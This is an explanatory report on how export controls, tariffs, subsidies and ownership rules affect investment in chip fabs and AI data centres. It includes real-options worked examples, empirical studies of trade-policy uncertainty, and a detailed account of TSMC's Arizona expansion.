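# How geopolitical alignment shapes investment in chip plants and AI data centres

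## Chip plants, data centres and the rules that bear on them

Chip plants and AI data centres are costly, long-lived and hard to move, and the companies that build them need governments' permission to trade across borders. A chip plant, or fab, makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. An AI data centre is a building, or more often a campus, full of computers that companies use to train and run AI models. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. Since then governments in America, Europe and Asia have used trade rules, subsidies and ownership laws to influence where companies build these facilities and who may use their output.

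How a government treats a company depends heavily on geopolitical alignment, meaning which group of states a country or company stands with on security and trade, and how firmly. In 2023, Japan and the Netherlands, home to the makers of many machines that fabs need, followed the United States with export restrictions aimed mainly at China. The Gulf states trade heavily with both the United States and China. Companies can also have awkward alignments. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, has most of its plants in Taiwan, which China claims, but earns most of its revenue from American customers and also runs a fab in Nanjing.

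Fairly few people make the decisions. The boards of chipmakers choose where a fab goes and what it will make. Hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large cloud data centres, choose the sites for computing, often on behalf of AI developers that rent it from them. Designers such as Nvidia decide which chipmakers get their orders, and so which plants fill up. Among government bodies, the US Commerce Department has the widest reach, since it runs export controls, investigates the case for national-security tariffs and hands out chip subsidies. Ministries in Taipei, The Hague, Tokyo, Seoul and Beijing have power over companies on their own soil, as does any host country, meaning one where a foreign company has a fab or data centre.

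### From design to data centre

Nvidia's Rubin AI processor, which was in full production by August 2026, depends on many countries. Nvidia designs it in California and owns no fab. NVIDIA (2026) reported that data centres brought in $89.0bn of its $96.2bn revenue in the quarter to 26 July.

TSMC makes the processor itself at its N3 node. A node is a generation of chipmaking technology, named in nanometres or angstroms, with smaller numbers for newer generations. N2 follows N3, and TSMC plans to start volume production of the next, A14, in 2028. AI chips are made at the leading edge, meaning the newest nodes in volume production. TSMC produces more than 90% of the advanced logic chips in AI servers, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States also compete at the leading edge but trail TSMC. Drawing on industry reports, Tom's Hardware's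 *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* puts TSMC's N2 capacity at about 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, against about 40,000 at Intel's comparable Arizona plant once it is fully running. N2 production is starting in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, both in Taiwan. TSMC's first Arizona fab makes chips at N4, an older node, and the second should start on N3 in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC has far larger plans for the site, which could bring its total investment there to $365bn, according to Stimson (2026), *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*.

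Every fab depends on imported machines. A leading-edge wafer goes through some 5,000 steps, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. American and Japanese firms supply much of the other equipment. A step that so few suppliers control is a chokepoint, because a state with authority over those suppliers can cut others off.

The processor also needs fast memory beside it, called high-bandwidth memory. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron make nearly all of it. Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC does most of this work for AI chips. Tom's Hardware counts 11 TSMC packaging sites, all in Taiwan, with one more planned for Arizona. TSMC expects capacity for its main packaging method to grow by 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, a nearly nineteenfold increase. Even so,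 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in July 2026 that packaging capacity was so short that it limited customers' growth. He welcomed a rival packaging technology because it would let TSMC sell more wafers.

Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, build the packaged chips into racks. Eastmoney's *海外研选* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites an October 2026 estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that a rack of 72 Rubin processors costs about $7.5m, roughly half of it for the processors. Each rack draws 220 kilowatts. The buyers are mostly hyperscalers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had combined capital spending of $413bn in 2025 and are projected to spend $600bn to $700bn in 2026 (Quartz, 2026). Bernstein also expects the United States to add about 18 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026, while AI equipment shipped worldwide that year would fill 35.5 gigawatts. Some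 of the difference is equipment that does not yet have a building, and some is equipment going abroad.

### Time, money and working lives

Chipmakers have to commit long before they know what demand will be. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that it takes more than five years to develop a technology, prepare the capacity and reach high-volume production. For A14 he gave five to seven years. TSMC therefore relies on customers' forecasts, but it has to discount them. Wei said that customers are honest about their own demand, but "all the truth together is not a truth", since each expects to win. TSMC also checks the progress of its customers' data centres, down to the racks, so that its chips do not end up in storage.

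At the same July meeting, TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56bn to $60–64bn, and it kept that range in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Between 70% and 80% of the money goes to advanced nodes, about 10% to specialty chips and the rest to packaging, testing and related work. The company is building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years. Land, buildings and machines made up 47% of its assets at the end of 2025, according to TSMC's *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements*.

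Data centres go up much faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks sites through satellite images and building permits, found in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that the largest American projects took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power, though some of those dates are projections. It allows about 150 days after the roof is on for fitting out the interior and installing racks.

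A data centre's size is measured by the electric power it can draw, in gigawatts (GW), and estimates of the cost per gigawatt vary widely. They depend partly on which power is counted. Epoch AI's figure is $44bn per gigawatt supplied to the servers, but about $30bn per gigawatt supplied to the whole site, because cooling and other equipment use some of the power. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) gives Nvidia's 2025 estimate as $50bn to $60bn and Bernstein's as about $35bn. Bernstein's figure for a Rubin site then rose to about $47bn in June 2026, as the Chinese journalist 卜 reported in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, and fell to $39.5bn by October. Cheaper racks explain about $5.5bn of that drop, largely because Bernstein cut its assumptions about memory prices and storage. The October figures range from $34.6bn to $39.5bn depending on the chip. Fabs take longer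 to build, but data centres take most of the industry's money. At October prices, TSMC's entire 2026 budget would pay for about one and a half gigawatts of Rubin capacity.

The two also age differently. TSMC says its N6 node was in its sixth year of volume production in 2025. Older nodes have lasted much longer. The company first sold 28-nanometre chips in 2011, and the fab it has been building in Dresden since 2024 will run that node among others. Chipmakers can also refit a plant for a newer node. For example, N3 reuses 85% to 90% of the tools that N5 needed. This record suggests that a fab has a working life of fifteen years or more, though the machines inside may change.

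An AI chip has a much shorter life. Google writes off its servers over six years, Amazon over five and Meta over four to five, according to Bernstein. Buildings and power equipment last considerably longer. Sales of a given chip drop off even sooner than the servers are written off. Bernstein expects shipments of Nvidia's B200 chip, measured by power draw, to fall from 9.9 GW in 2025 to 0.2 GW in 2027.

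That difference dominates the yearly cost. Epoch AI converts a purchase price into an annual charge by multiplying it by a capital recovery factor, r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where r is the annual cost of capital and n is the asset's life in years. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings, so a dollar of servers costs nearly twice as much per year as a dollar of building. In this model, a site with one gigawatt of servers costs about $8.5bn a year, or about $13bn if the hardware lasts only three years and about $7bn if it lasts seven. That $6bn gap is more than four times Bernstein's estimate of a one-gigawatt site's annual electricity bill, which assumes expensive power. Because the hardware is short-lived, export rules also continue to affect data centres abroad after they are built. If a host country loses access to new chips, its buildings remain usable, but the computers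 in them are due for replacement within about five years.

### Four tools that change what an investment is worth

An export control forbids sending listed goods or technology abroad without an export licence from the government, which can limit the licence, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. US controls also cover many foreign-made products that rely on US technology or tools, so TSMC has to follow them in Taiwan. Controls can hurt an investment by taking customers away from a plant that makes restricted chips, or by depriving a plant in a restricted country of machines, parts and servicing. A plant cut off from these supplies may still be profitable, but its owner can no longer count on upgrading it.

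Tariffs, which are taxes on imports, influence investment by changing prices. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the US president impose them on national-security grounds after a Commerce Department investigation. In January 2026 President Trump used it to put a 25% duty on a narrow group of advanced AI chips. A duty makes a plant inside the border more valuable relative to one outside it, but it also raises costs for data centres that have to import servers, unless the government exempts them. At a ceremony in Arizona on 4 December 2026, Trump said that his tariffs rewarded companies that built in the country, according to trend's Austrian report *TSMC investiert weitere 100 Milliarden Dollar in den USA* (2026). Washington has also offered duty-free quotas to Taiwanese chipmakers that build in the United States. The strength of these incentives depends on how confident a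 company is that the duty will still exist when its plant opens.

Subsidies reduce what the builder pays. The American programme responded to a fall in the US share of world chipmaking capacity, from about 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The CHIPS Act of August 2022 set aside $39bn for incentives. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded up to $30.7bn to 19 companies for 40 projects, and it was to pay each company as it reached agreed milestones, the last of them in 2033. A separate tax credit returns a fixed share of capital spending, first 25% and now 35%, so a company that spends $10bn on qualifying plant gets $3.5bn back. Companies can plan around the credit more easily than a grant, which they must negotiate and a later administration may reopen. But the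 credit covers only projects that begin construction before 31 December 2026.

Limits on foreign ownership restrict who may invest in a company and who may buy it. A US government committee reviews foreign purchases of American companies and can recommend that the president block one. Since January 2025 a separate rule has restricted American investment in certain Chinese chip and AI companies. Companies that take CHIPS Act grants accept ten-year limits on expanding in China, and Taiwan's government reviews large foreign investments by its own companies. Such rules reduce the number of possible buyers, and so the price an owner could get by selling. Governments can also impose them after an investment is made. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and suspended those powers seven weeks later.

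### Rule changes since October 2022

The table is a selection, and most of its entries fall before February 2026. Dates are those of announcement unless the entry gives another.

| Date | Government | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | United States | Restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools |
| 23 July 2023 | Japan | Licence requirement for 23 types of chipmaking equipment takes effect |
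| 1 August 2023 | China | Licence requirement for gallium and germanium takes effect |
| 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | Licence requirement for more lithography machines takes effect |
| 22 September 2023 | United States | Sets limits on expansion in China for companies with CHIPS Act grants |
| 17 October 2023 | United States | Extends chip controls to more products and more countries |
| 2 December 2024 | United States | Adds high-bandwidth memory and further tools to the China controls |
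| 3 December 2024 | China | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| 2 January 2025 | United States | Limits on investment in Chinese chip and AI companies take effect |
| 13 January 2025 | United States | Issues the "AI diffusion" rule, a worldwide licence system for AI chips |
| April 2025 | United States | Requires licences for sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip |
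| 13 May 2025 | United States | Announces that it will withdraw the AI diffusion rule |
| 4 July 2025 | United States | Raises the chip investment tax credit from 25% to 35% |
| August 2025 | United States | Agrees to license H20 sales for a share of the revenue |
| August 2025 | United States | Agrees to take 9.9% of Intel in return for its grants |
| 29 August 2025 | United States | Ends, from 31 December, standing permission for Samsung and SK Hynix to send US tools to their Chinese plants |
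| 29 September 2025 | United States | Extends export blacklist to companies at least half-owned by those on it |
| 30 September 2025 | Netherlands | Takes powers over decisions at Nexperia |
| 9 October 2025 | China | Widens export controls on rare earths |
| 10 November 2025 | United States, China | Suspend the September ownership rule and the October rare-earth controls for a year |
| 19 November 2025 | United States | Approves sales of advanced chips to state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia |
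| 13 January 2026 | United States | Moves to case-by-case review of sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 |
| 14 January 2026 | United States | Sets a 25% Section 232 tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips |
| 15 January 2026 | United States, Taiwan | Announce a trade deal that ties chip-tariff relief to building US plants |
| 30 September 2026 | United States | Final year of CHIPS Act incentive funding ends |
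| 31 December 2026 | United States | Cut-off for starting construction under the 35% tax credit |

Some of these measures were short-lived. The American ownership rule of September 2025 was in force for six weeks. The Commerce Department dropped the AI diffusion rule four months after issuing it, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Nvidia needed a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and had a deal to get one by August. The controls on chipmaking tools have been steadier. The Biden administration added to them in 2023 and 2024, and they stayed in place after the change of president in 2025. Investors can plan with some confidence that the US will keep trying to keep China from the leading edge, but with much less confidence about the rules for any particular chip or buyer.

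Even the most stable of these rules is recent compared with the time it takes to develop a chip process and run the plants that use it. By Wei's timing, work on A14, which should enter volume production in 2028, began between 2021 and 2023, before most of the entries in the table existed. If A14 lasts as long as the 28-nanometre node has, its fabs will have to stay profitable well into the 2040s. A hyperscaler, by contrast, re-equips a data centre about every five years and can reassess the politics each time.

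## When it pays to wait and when it pays to build

The usual way to judge an investment is to estimate what it will earn over its life, in today's money, and subtract what it costs. If this net present value is positive, the company should build. The test works when a company must build now or not at all, but chipmakers and hyperscalers can often wait until they know more about the rules their plants will face.

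Waiting can be valuable when an investment is irreversible, meaning the company cannot recover the money if it drops the project. Much of the cost of a fab is irreversible, because a rule that closes the plant's market also makes the plant worth less to every other chipmaker that might buy it.

### A fab that a rule might close

Suppose a fab costs $20bn. It will be worth $32bn if its market stays open, or $12bn if a government closes that market with an export control. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the company will know in a year which one has occurred. For simplicity, a dollar next year is worth the same as a dollar today.

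On average the fab is worth 22 and costs 20, so building now is worth 2 and passes the usual test. A company that waits will build only if the market stays open, for a gain of 12, and will otherwise lose nothing. At even odds, waiting is worth 6. The difference of 4 is the option value, or what the company gains by being able to decide later, when more is known. A company that builds now spends 20 and gives up an opportunity worth 6, so its full cost is 26, which is more than the fab is worth.

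The 4 comes entirely from the bad outcome. If the company builds and the market closes, it has paid 20 for a fab worth 12. That is a mistake of 8, and it happens half the time. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, turned this reasoning into a general rule. He published the paper in a journal in 1983, long before he chaired the US Federal Reserve. An investor should commit only if:

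cost of delay > probability that next period's news reveals a mistake × expected size of that mistake

In the example, delay costs nothing and the right-hand side is 4, so the company should wait.

Under this rule, the size of the good outcome does not affect the choice between building and waiting. If the open market were worth 42 instead of 32, building now would be worth 7 and waiting 11, and the gap would still be 4. If the two outcomes were 40 and 4, the fab would still be worth 22 on average and building now would still be worth 2, but waiting would be worth 10. Greater uncertainty therefore gives a company more reason to wait, even if its average prospects are unchanged. Bernanke proved that this holds even for investors who enjoy risk.

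The news must also arrive soon enough to be useful. Bernanke noted that uncertainty has no effect on the decision if it is unlikely to shrink soon. If the company in the example would not learn the answer for twenty years, it should build now for its gain of 2. A chip company may gain by waiting for the result of a tariff investigation if it expects the result to last, but it gains much less by waiting for the next revision of a rule that Washington keeps changing. A firm that acted on the H20 licence rule of April 2025 would have had to reconsider by August.

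Bernanke's own example was an economy that imports energy and suddenly faces a cartel of energy exporters. Investors can buy energy-hungry machines, which pay very well if the cartel collapses and badly if it survives, or energy-saving machines, which earn a middling return either way. Bernanke showed that they may buy neither, even though all the machines earn something and idle money earns nothing. If the cartel has an even chance of surviving another period, and investors value next period's income at 90% of this period's, investment stops when the worst return is less than 82% of the middling one and the middling one is less than 82% of the best. Investors grow more confident in the cartel with each period that it lasts, and once they are sure enough that it will survive, they rush into energy-saving machines. A chipmaker has much the same choice between a plant that relies on Chinese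 customers and one that does not.

Real projects seldom turn on one announcement. The standard textbook, which the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck published in 1994, covers projects whose value moves up and down continually. The company should build only when the value of the project reaches V*, a multiple of its cost I:

V* = I × β / (β − 1), where β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √[((r − δ)/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²]

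Here r is the interest rate, σ is the typical yearly swing in the project's value, and δ is the income lost by each year of waiting, as a share of that value. If r and δ are both 4% and σ is 20%, β is 2 and the company should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If σ is 40%, the multiple rises to 3.7. McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* had earlier found that waiting until a project is worth twice its cost could be right for "surprisingly reasonable" assumptions. But the multiple falls quickly as the income lost by waiting rises. If δ is 12%, with r at 4% and σ at 20%, it is only about 1.2.

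### Reasons to build early

Delay is expensive when rivals are building too. Suppose they take some of the fab's customers during a year's wait, so the late fab is worth 23 in an open market instead of 32. Waiting is then worth half of 3, or 1.5, and building now is better at 2. By Bernanke's rule, delay costs 4.5 on average, more than the expected mistake of 4. Waiting is still better if the late fab would be worth more than 24 in an open market.

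The company can also split the decision. It spends 2 now on land and a shell, which keeps the original opening date, and decides in a year whether to spend the other 18. If the market stays open, it pays 18 for a fab worth 32, a gain of 14. If the market closes, the fab would be worth only 12, so it stops and writes off the shell. Splitting the decision is therefore worth 5 on average (half of 14, minus the 2 already spent), much better than building outright or waiting while rivals build. Waiting would be worth 6 if delay cost nothing, so the company in effect pays 1 on average to keep the opening date.

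Majd and Pindyck (1987), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, apply the same reasoning to a whole construction programme. They model a project that earns nothing until it is complete, but the company can change the pace of spending as news arrives. The usual test assumes a fixed spending plan, so it leaves out the value of being able to slow down or stop. A chipmaker has this choice when it finishes the building first, then orders machines only as customers commit.

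Suppose the company can also claim a tax credit of 35%, the current American rate for chip plants, but only for work begun now. Building now then costs 13 and has a net value of 9. If the company stages the project, it has 11.7 left to pay next year after the credit. A fab in a closed market is worth 12, so finishing it would still gain the company 0.3. The company will therefore finish whatever happens, and staging also has a net value of 9.

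| Value to the company, $bn | Build now | Wait a year | Spend 2 now, decide in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay costs nothing | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Rivals gain from delay | 2 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Rivals gain, and a 35% credit covers only work begun now | 9 | 1.5 | 9 |

The credit removes any reason to wait and makes the right to stop worthless. It costs the government 7 but improves the company's best result by only 4, from 5 to 9. The other 3 is spent finishing fabs in closed markets, where the remaining work costs 6 more than the finished fab is worth. A government might still think this a fair price for a plant on its own soil. But if the fab were worth 10 in a closed market, the company would again stop when the market closed, and staging would be better than building outright.

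Customers can make building now the better choice by paying early. A non-refundable fee of 5 to reserve capacity in the fab, offered only if work starts now, would raise the value of building now from 2 to 7. That is more than the company could get by waiting, even if delay cost it nothing. The customer has to commit money, because a forecast costs it nothing, which is why TSMC gives forecasts less weight. The company must also be able to keep the fee if the rules change, since an export control may bar the customer from taking the chips.

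Long building times also weaken the case for waiting. A company that waits for good news may open its plant after good times have passed. In 1996 Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed that a long building lag can reverse the usual effect of uncertainty. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, reworked their model to get an exact solution. With a short lag, uncertainty reduces investment. With a long enough lag, investment first rises with uncertainty and then falls, and the range over which it rises widens as the lag grows.

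*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models an electricity company that faces uncertain demand and loses money on both shortages and idle capacity. If a plant takes one year to build, more uncertainty makes the company invest later and build larger plants. If it takes eight years, uncertainty has much less effect, and under plausible assumptions more of it makes the company build slightly earlier and smaller. TSMC also loses sales during shortages and money on idle fabs, and its lead time of more than five years for a new process is closer to the eight-year case. But the model covers constant fluctuations in demand, not the risk that a government will suddenly close a market, so it is a better guide to how TSMC should respond to swings in AI demand than to a possible ban.

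Data centres are quicker to build, so on timing alone political uncertainty should delay them more than it delays fabs. But a data centre's computers soon need replacing anyway, so a bad decision about a site does less lasting damage, which is a reason to delay them less. Firms must also decide whether to buy the current generation of computers or wait for better and cheaper ones. Bernanke studied this kind of choice in 1980 and found that it depends on the expected improvement, how much the firm loses by waiting and how much it can soon learn about where the technology is heading. With AI chips, all three can be large.

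### How much uncertainty reduces investment

*Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compares option theory with Canadian copper mines' decisions to add capacity. The theory explained the size and timing of the investments well, while the net present value test did not fit the data. In an experiment in *Investment under Uncertainty*, the investment choices of students and professional traders broadly fitted the rule that only the bad outcome matters. A copper mine is a fair comparison for a fab because neither can be moved. But the risk to a mine is mostly the price of copper, which changes daily and has a long record.

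Handley and Limão (2012), in *Trade and Investment under Policy Uncertainty*, studied Portugal's entry into the European Community in 1986. Portuguese exporters already had tariff preferences there but could not be sure of keeping them. Entering a foreign market requires spending that a firm cannot recover, so doubt about future tariffs should keep some firms from exporting. Handley and Limão modelled that decision, measured how much profit firms in each industry would lose if the preferences ended, and fitted the model to records of which firms exported what. They inferred that exporters had put the chance of losing the preferences at 39% before Portugal joined and at zero afterwards. Changes in trade policy explained 61% of the growth in the number of exporting firms and 87% of the growth in export value.

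Lower tariffs explained only 40–50% of the policy effect on trade with Spain, which joined at the same time, and 10–20% for the ten existing members. Most of the rest came from the end of uncertainty. The 39% comes from fitting the model to the data, not from asking exporters, and entering a foreign market is far cheaper than building a fab. Still, the lesson for governments is that a credible promise can increase investment even if nothing else changes. A promise that companies doubt can have the opposite effect. Handley and Limão cite a 1991 model by the economist Dani Rodrik in which a new investment tax credit can reduce investment if firms think its withdrawal is likely or costly enough.

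*The economic effects of trade policy uncertainty* (Caldara, Iacoviello and colleagues, 2019) studied American companies during the first Trump administration's tariff disputes. It searched transcripts of earnings calls, the quarterly meetings where executives answer analysts' questions, for words such as "tariff" near words such as "risk", and tracked the capital stock of 1,482 farming, mining and manufacturing firms from 2015 to 2018. A year after a firm began to voice such worries, its capital was about 2% lower than that of a similar firm that had not. The share of listed firms voicing them rose from 2.8% in 2017 to 13.2% in 2018, which the paper estimates lowered American business investment by about 1%. A separate statistical model, using national data back to 1960, estimated a fall of 1% to 2% for about a year.

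Executives might blame trade policy for cuts that they would have made anyway. Caldara and colleagues checked for this by dropping their measures of each firm's investment opportunities, and the result barely changed. They also found that mentions of trade policy without words of uncertainty had a smaller and less certain effect. Across industries in 2018, the new tariffs had no significant effect on investment once the equation included the measure of uncertainty. These results are fairly good evidence that uncertainty reduced investment beyond any effect of the tariffs.

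Wars seem to have larger effects. *The Effects of the War on Ukraine on Global Corporate Investment* (Caldara, McHenry and colleagues, 2026) uses earnings calls from more than 6,500 firms in 50 countries. Firms that discussed the war around the time of Russia's invasion in February 2022 went on to invest roughly 10% less than comparable firms that did not, and the gap lasted for several quarters. The result held when the comparison was with an artificial group whose investment had followed the same path before the war. But the executives talked mostly about supply chains, inflation and energy costs, so much of the gap may be a response to losses firms had already suffered rather than a decision to wait for news.

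The tariffs of 2025 were much larger than those of 2018. *Trade Policy Sentiment and Corporate Investment* (Caldara, Ferrante and colleagues, 2026) used AI language models to rate how executives at about 3,000 US companies spoke of tariffs. Firms with more negative views had substantially lower investment growth in 2025 than in 2024. Share prices also fell, and *Trade Policy Shocks and Corporate Valuations* (Beyer, Tong and Zhou, 2026) found the sharpest initial falls among firms that both traded heavily with the United States and were sensitive to uncertainty. Ostry (2026) reports research in which unpredictable trade policy did about three times as much damage as tariffs to foreign direct investment (companies' spending on businesses and plants abroad).

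The AI boom makes such losses hard to see in national totals. *The Cost of Uncertainty* (2026), by the consultancy Oxford Economics, estimates how much business investment ten large economies lost to policy uncertainty in 2025. The International Chamber of Commerce, which commissioned the work, reports a loss of $74bn in the United States, partly masked by AI spending. That is less than a fifth of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on capital projects that year. Ferrante, Prestipino and colleagues (2026), in *Tariffs, Investment, and the Missing Trade Collapse*, calculate that without the investment boom, US imports would have fallen by 10% and economic activity by 0.7%. They also note that the 2025 tariffs fell mainly on consumer goods and largely spared capital goods. Companies building data centres therefore faced lower tariffs than the headline rates suggest.

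Studies of the chip industry are less conclusive. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, examined research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries since 2017. It found no substantial evidence that export controls had harmed innovation. In *Decoupling Risks*, Long (2025) argues for keeping controls to a minimum. She estimates that in the first year after a complete break with China, American chip firms would lose about $77bn of sales and South Korean firms would gain about $21bn. The findings are compatible, because a complete break is hypothetical and much harsher than any control in force. Neither study measures whether uncertainty about the rules has delayed a fab.

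The general estimates suggest that the average effect would be modest. A 2% fall in a worried firm's capital is small beside the growth in demand for AI chips, which led TSMC to raise its 2026 budget by about 15% during a tariff dispute. Delay has become very expensive, so in theory uncertainty has to be severe before waiting pays. But an average can hide large effects on particular projects. A plant that depends on one restricted market, such as a memory fab in China that needs American tools, has far more at stake in the next rule than the typical firm in these samples.

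### What the theory leaves out

The worked example assumes even odds, but nobody has a good way to estimate the chance that a government will close a market. There are few past cases, and the people who will decide may not know themselves. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Delaney, an economist at King's Business School in London, combines it with building delays and finds that dislike of unknown odds can reduce the value of waiting. In the example, a cautious company might fear that the chance of an open market is as low as 30% and plan for that. Waiting at no cost is then worth 3.6 to it instead of 6, because waiting pays off only when the market stays open. Building now looks worse still, with a loss of 2.

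A company can sometimes choose well without knowing the odds. Suppose that rivals gain from delay and there is no tax credit, and let q be the chance that the market stays open. Building now is worth 20q − 8, waiting is worth 3q and staging is worth 14q − 2. Building now is better than waiting only when q is above about 47%, so a company with only those two choices needs a fairly exact estimate of q. But staging is the best of the three whenever q is between about 18% and 100%. With the tax credit, starting now is better than waiting whenever q exceeds about 6%. A board's disagreement about politics may therefore matter less than it seems if the company can build in stages or has a large enough subsidy.

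Staging works this well in the example only because the shell is cheap and building it keeps the project fully on schedule. A partly built fab may lose its place in the queue for machines, and its engineers may leave.

The theory also assumes that political news arrives regardless of what the company does. In practice, building may change the odds of an open market, as it does for Taiwanese chipmakers seeking duty-free quotas in the United States. If starting the fab now raised those odds from 50% to 70%, building would be worth 6, the same as waiting if waiting cost nothing. Building can also lower the odds, because the owner cannot move a finished fab and the government then has less reason to offer good terms, a problem economists call hold-up. If building lowered the chance of an open market to 40%, the fab would be worth exactly what it cost.

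Governments also count benefits that no company would. Suppose a state values having the fab on its soil at 10 for security, on top of the fab's commercial value. The fab is then worth 22 to the state even in a closed market, more than the 20 it costs. The state would want the fab whatever the news, so it gains nothing by waiting and will pay a reluctant company to start. A rival state may go further and build plants that lose money, to deny others a market or to protect itself from their export controls. A company that predicts such a rival's behaviour from the rival's profits will expect it to stop building long before it does.

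## How pledges turn into plants

A company that expects the rules to change benefits from committing in steps, because it can stop between them. Chipmakers build this way, but headlines usually give the total for a whole plan, often including plants not yet started. In December 2026, TSMC's official total for its campus in Phoenix, Arizona, was $265bn for 12 fabs and packaging plants, and one of the 12 was in volume production.

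### What a company has committed at each step

A pledge is an announced investment total that does not bind the company to spend it by a given date. It costs almost nothing to make, though breaking one may hurt the company when it next needs tariff relief or an export licence. Companies may also buy land early. In January 2026 TSMC agreed to pay $197m for a site in Arizona with room for at least five more fabs, according to Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026). That is less than 0.1% of TSMC's current announced total for Arizona, and it could resell the land.

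Many American projects then sought a federal award under the CHIPS Act. Applicants first signed preliminary terms, which guaranteed them nothing, and the Commerce Department then checked their plans and negotiated a final award. For TSMC, this took seven months, from April to November 2024. The Congressional Research Service counted 12 companies with preliminary terms but no final award in June 2026, including the chipmaker Wolfspeed, which stood to receive up to $750m. A signed award binds the government more than the company, because the department pays by milestone and a company that stops building mainly loses the payments still to come.

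Groundbreaking starts the spending that a company cannot recover. Foundations, clean rooms and water systems are worth little unless someone makes chips there.

Tool installation takes the most money, since machines make up most of the cost of a leading-edge fab. But the machines keep some of their value if the plant fails, because the owner can move them to another site or, where export controls allow, sell them.

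Volume production begins some months later. TSMC was installing machines at its second Arizona fab by October 2026, most of a year before production is due to start. Revenue starts with production, but a new fab usually earns little at first. TSMC expected the start-up of its N2 plants in Taiwan to lower its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026.

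### Arizona from $12bn to $265bn

TSMC announced the Arizona project in May 2020 as one fab costing $12bn. In December 2022 it added a second fab and raised the total to about $40bn, with N4 production to start in 2024 and N3 in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). In April 2024 it added a third fab, raising the total to $65bn. In March 2025 it added $100bn, bringing the total to $165bn for six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. It added another $100bn in July 2026.

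The newer sums came with much less detail. When analysts asked in July how many plants the latest $100bn would pay for, Wei said "probably additional four or more", and agreed that this counted packaging plants as well as fabs. But the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* described all four as fabs for N2 or newer nodes. Wei said that TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, and that timing "will depend on the market situation" and on customers' demand.

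On 4 December 2026, Wei said at a ceremony for the fifth fab that TSMC was investing an additional $100bn. Trump, also at the ceremony, said this brought the total to $365bn, which Stimson reported that day. In Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026), a TSMC spokesperson then corrected the figure, saying that Wei had meant the sum he announced in July and that the official total "remains US$265 billion". Asked about the difference, a White House official repeated $365bn. TSMC's figure is the better one to use because only TSMC can commit the money.

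| Arizona plant | State in early December 2026 | Start of volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 (N4) | In production | Late 2024 |
| Fab 2 (N3) | Building finished, machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Fab 3 (N2) | Under construction | No firm date |
| Fab 4 | Early construction | No firm date |
| First packaging plant | Early construction | No firm date |
| Fab 5 | Broke ground on 4 December | No firm date |
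| Fab 6, second packaging plant and four more plants | No confirmed start | No firm date |

Machines should start to arrive at Fab 3 in September 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). If they take as long to bring into use as those at Fab 2, volume production would begin around the middle of 2028. TSMC confirmed in April 2026 that it had begun initial work on Fab 4 and the packaging plant, according to *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (Phoenix Business Journal, 2026). *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab* (Faisal, 2026) found no announced node, capacity or date for Fab 5. Electronics360 reported in January that Fabs 3 to 6 would be in production by 2030, but Wei's answer in July was less definite.

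Half of the 12 plants therefore exist only as pledges. TSMC's plans also leave little room to build them soon. In October TSMC told investors that, besides its 13 plants in Taiwan, it would build five or six abroad over the next several years. Fabs 2, 3 and 4 and the first packaging plant in Arizona, plus the plants under way in Japan and Germany, already make six.

TSMC's budget also suggests that its Arizona pledge will take many years to fulfil. The City of Phoenix expects the campus to hold about 30% of TSMC's capacity for N2 and newer nodes once the announced fabs are complete. If Arizona also took 30% of the company's spending, $265bn would take about 14 years to spend at the 2026 rate of about $62bn a year, or about ten years if the yearly budget rose to the $90bn that the bank UBS forecasts for 2027. TSMC had only about 3,500 employees in Arizona in July, compared with the 18,000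 jobs that Wei expects there.

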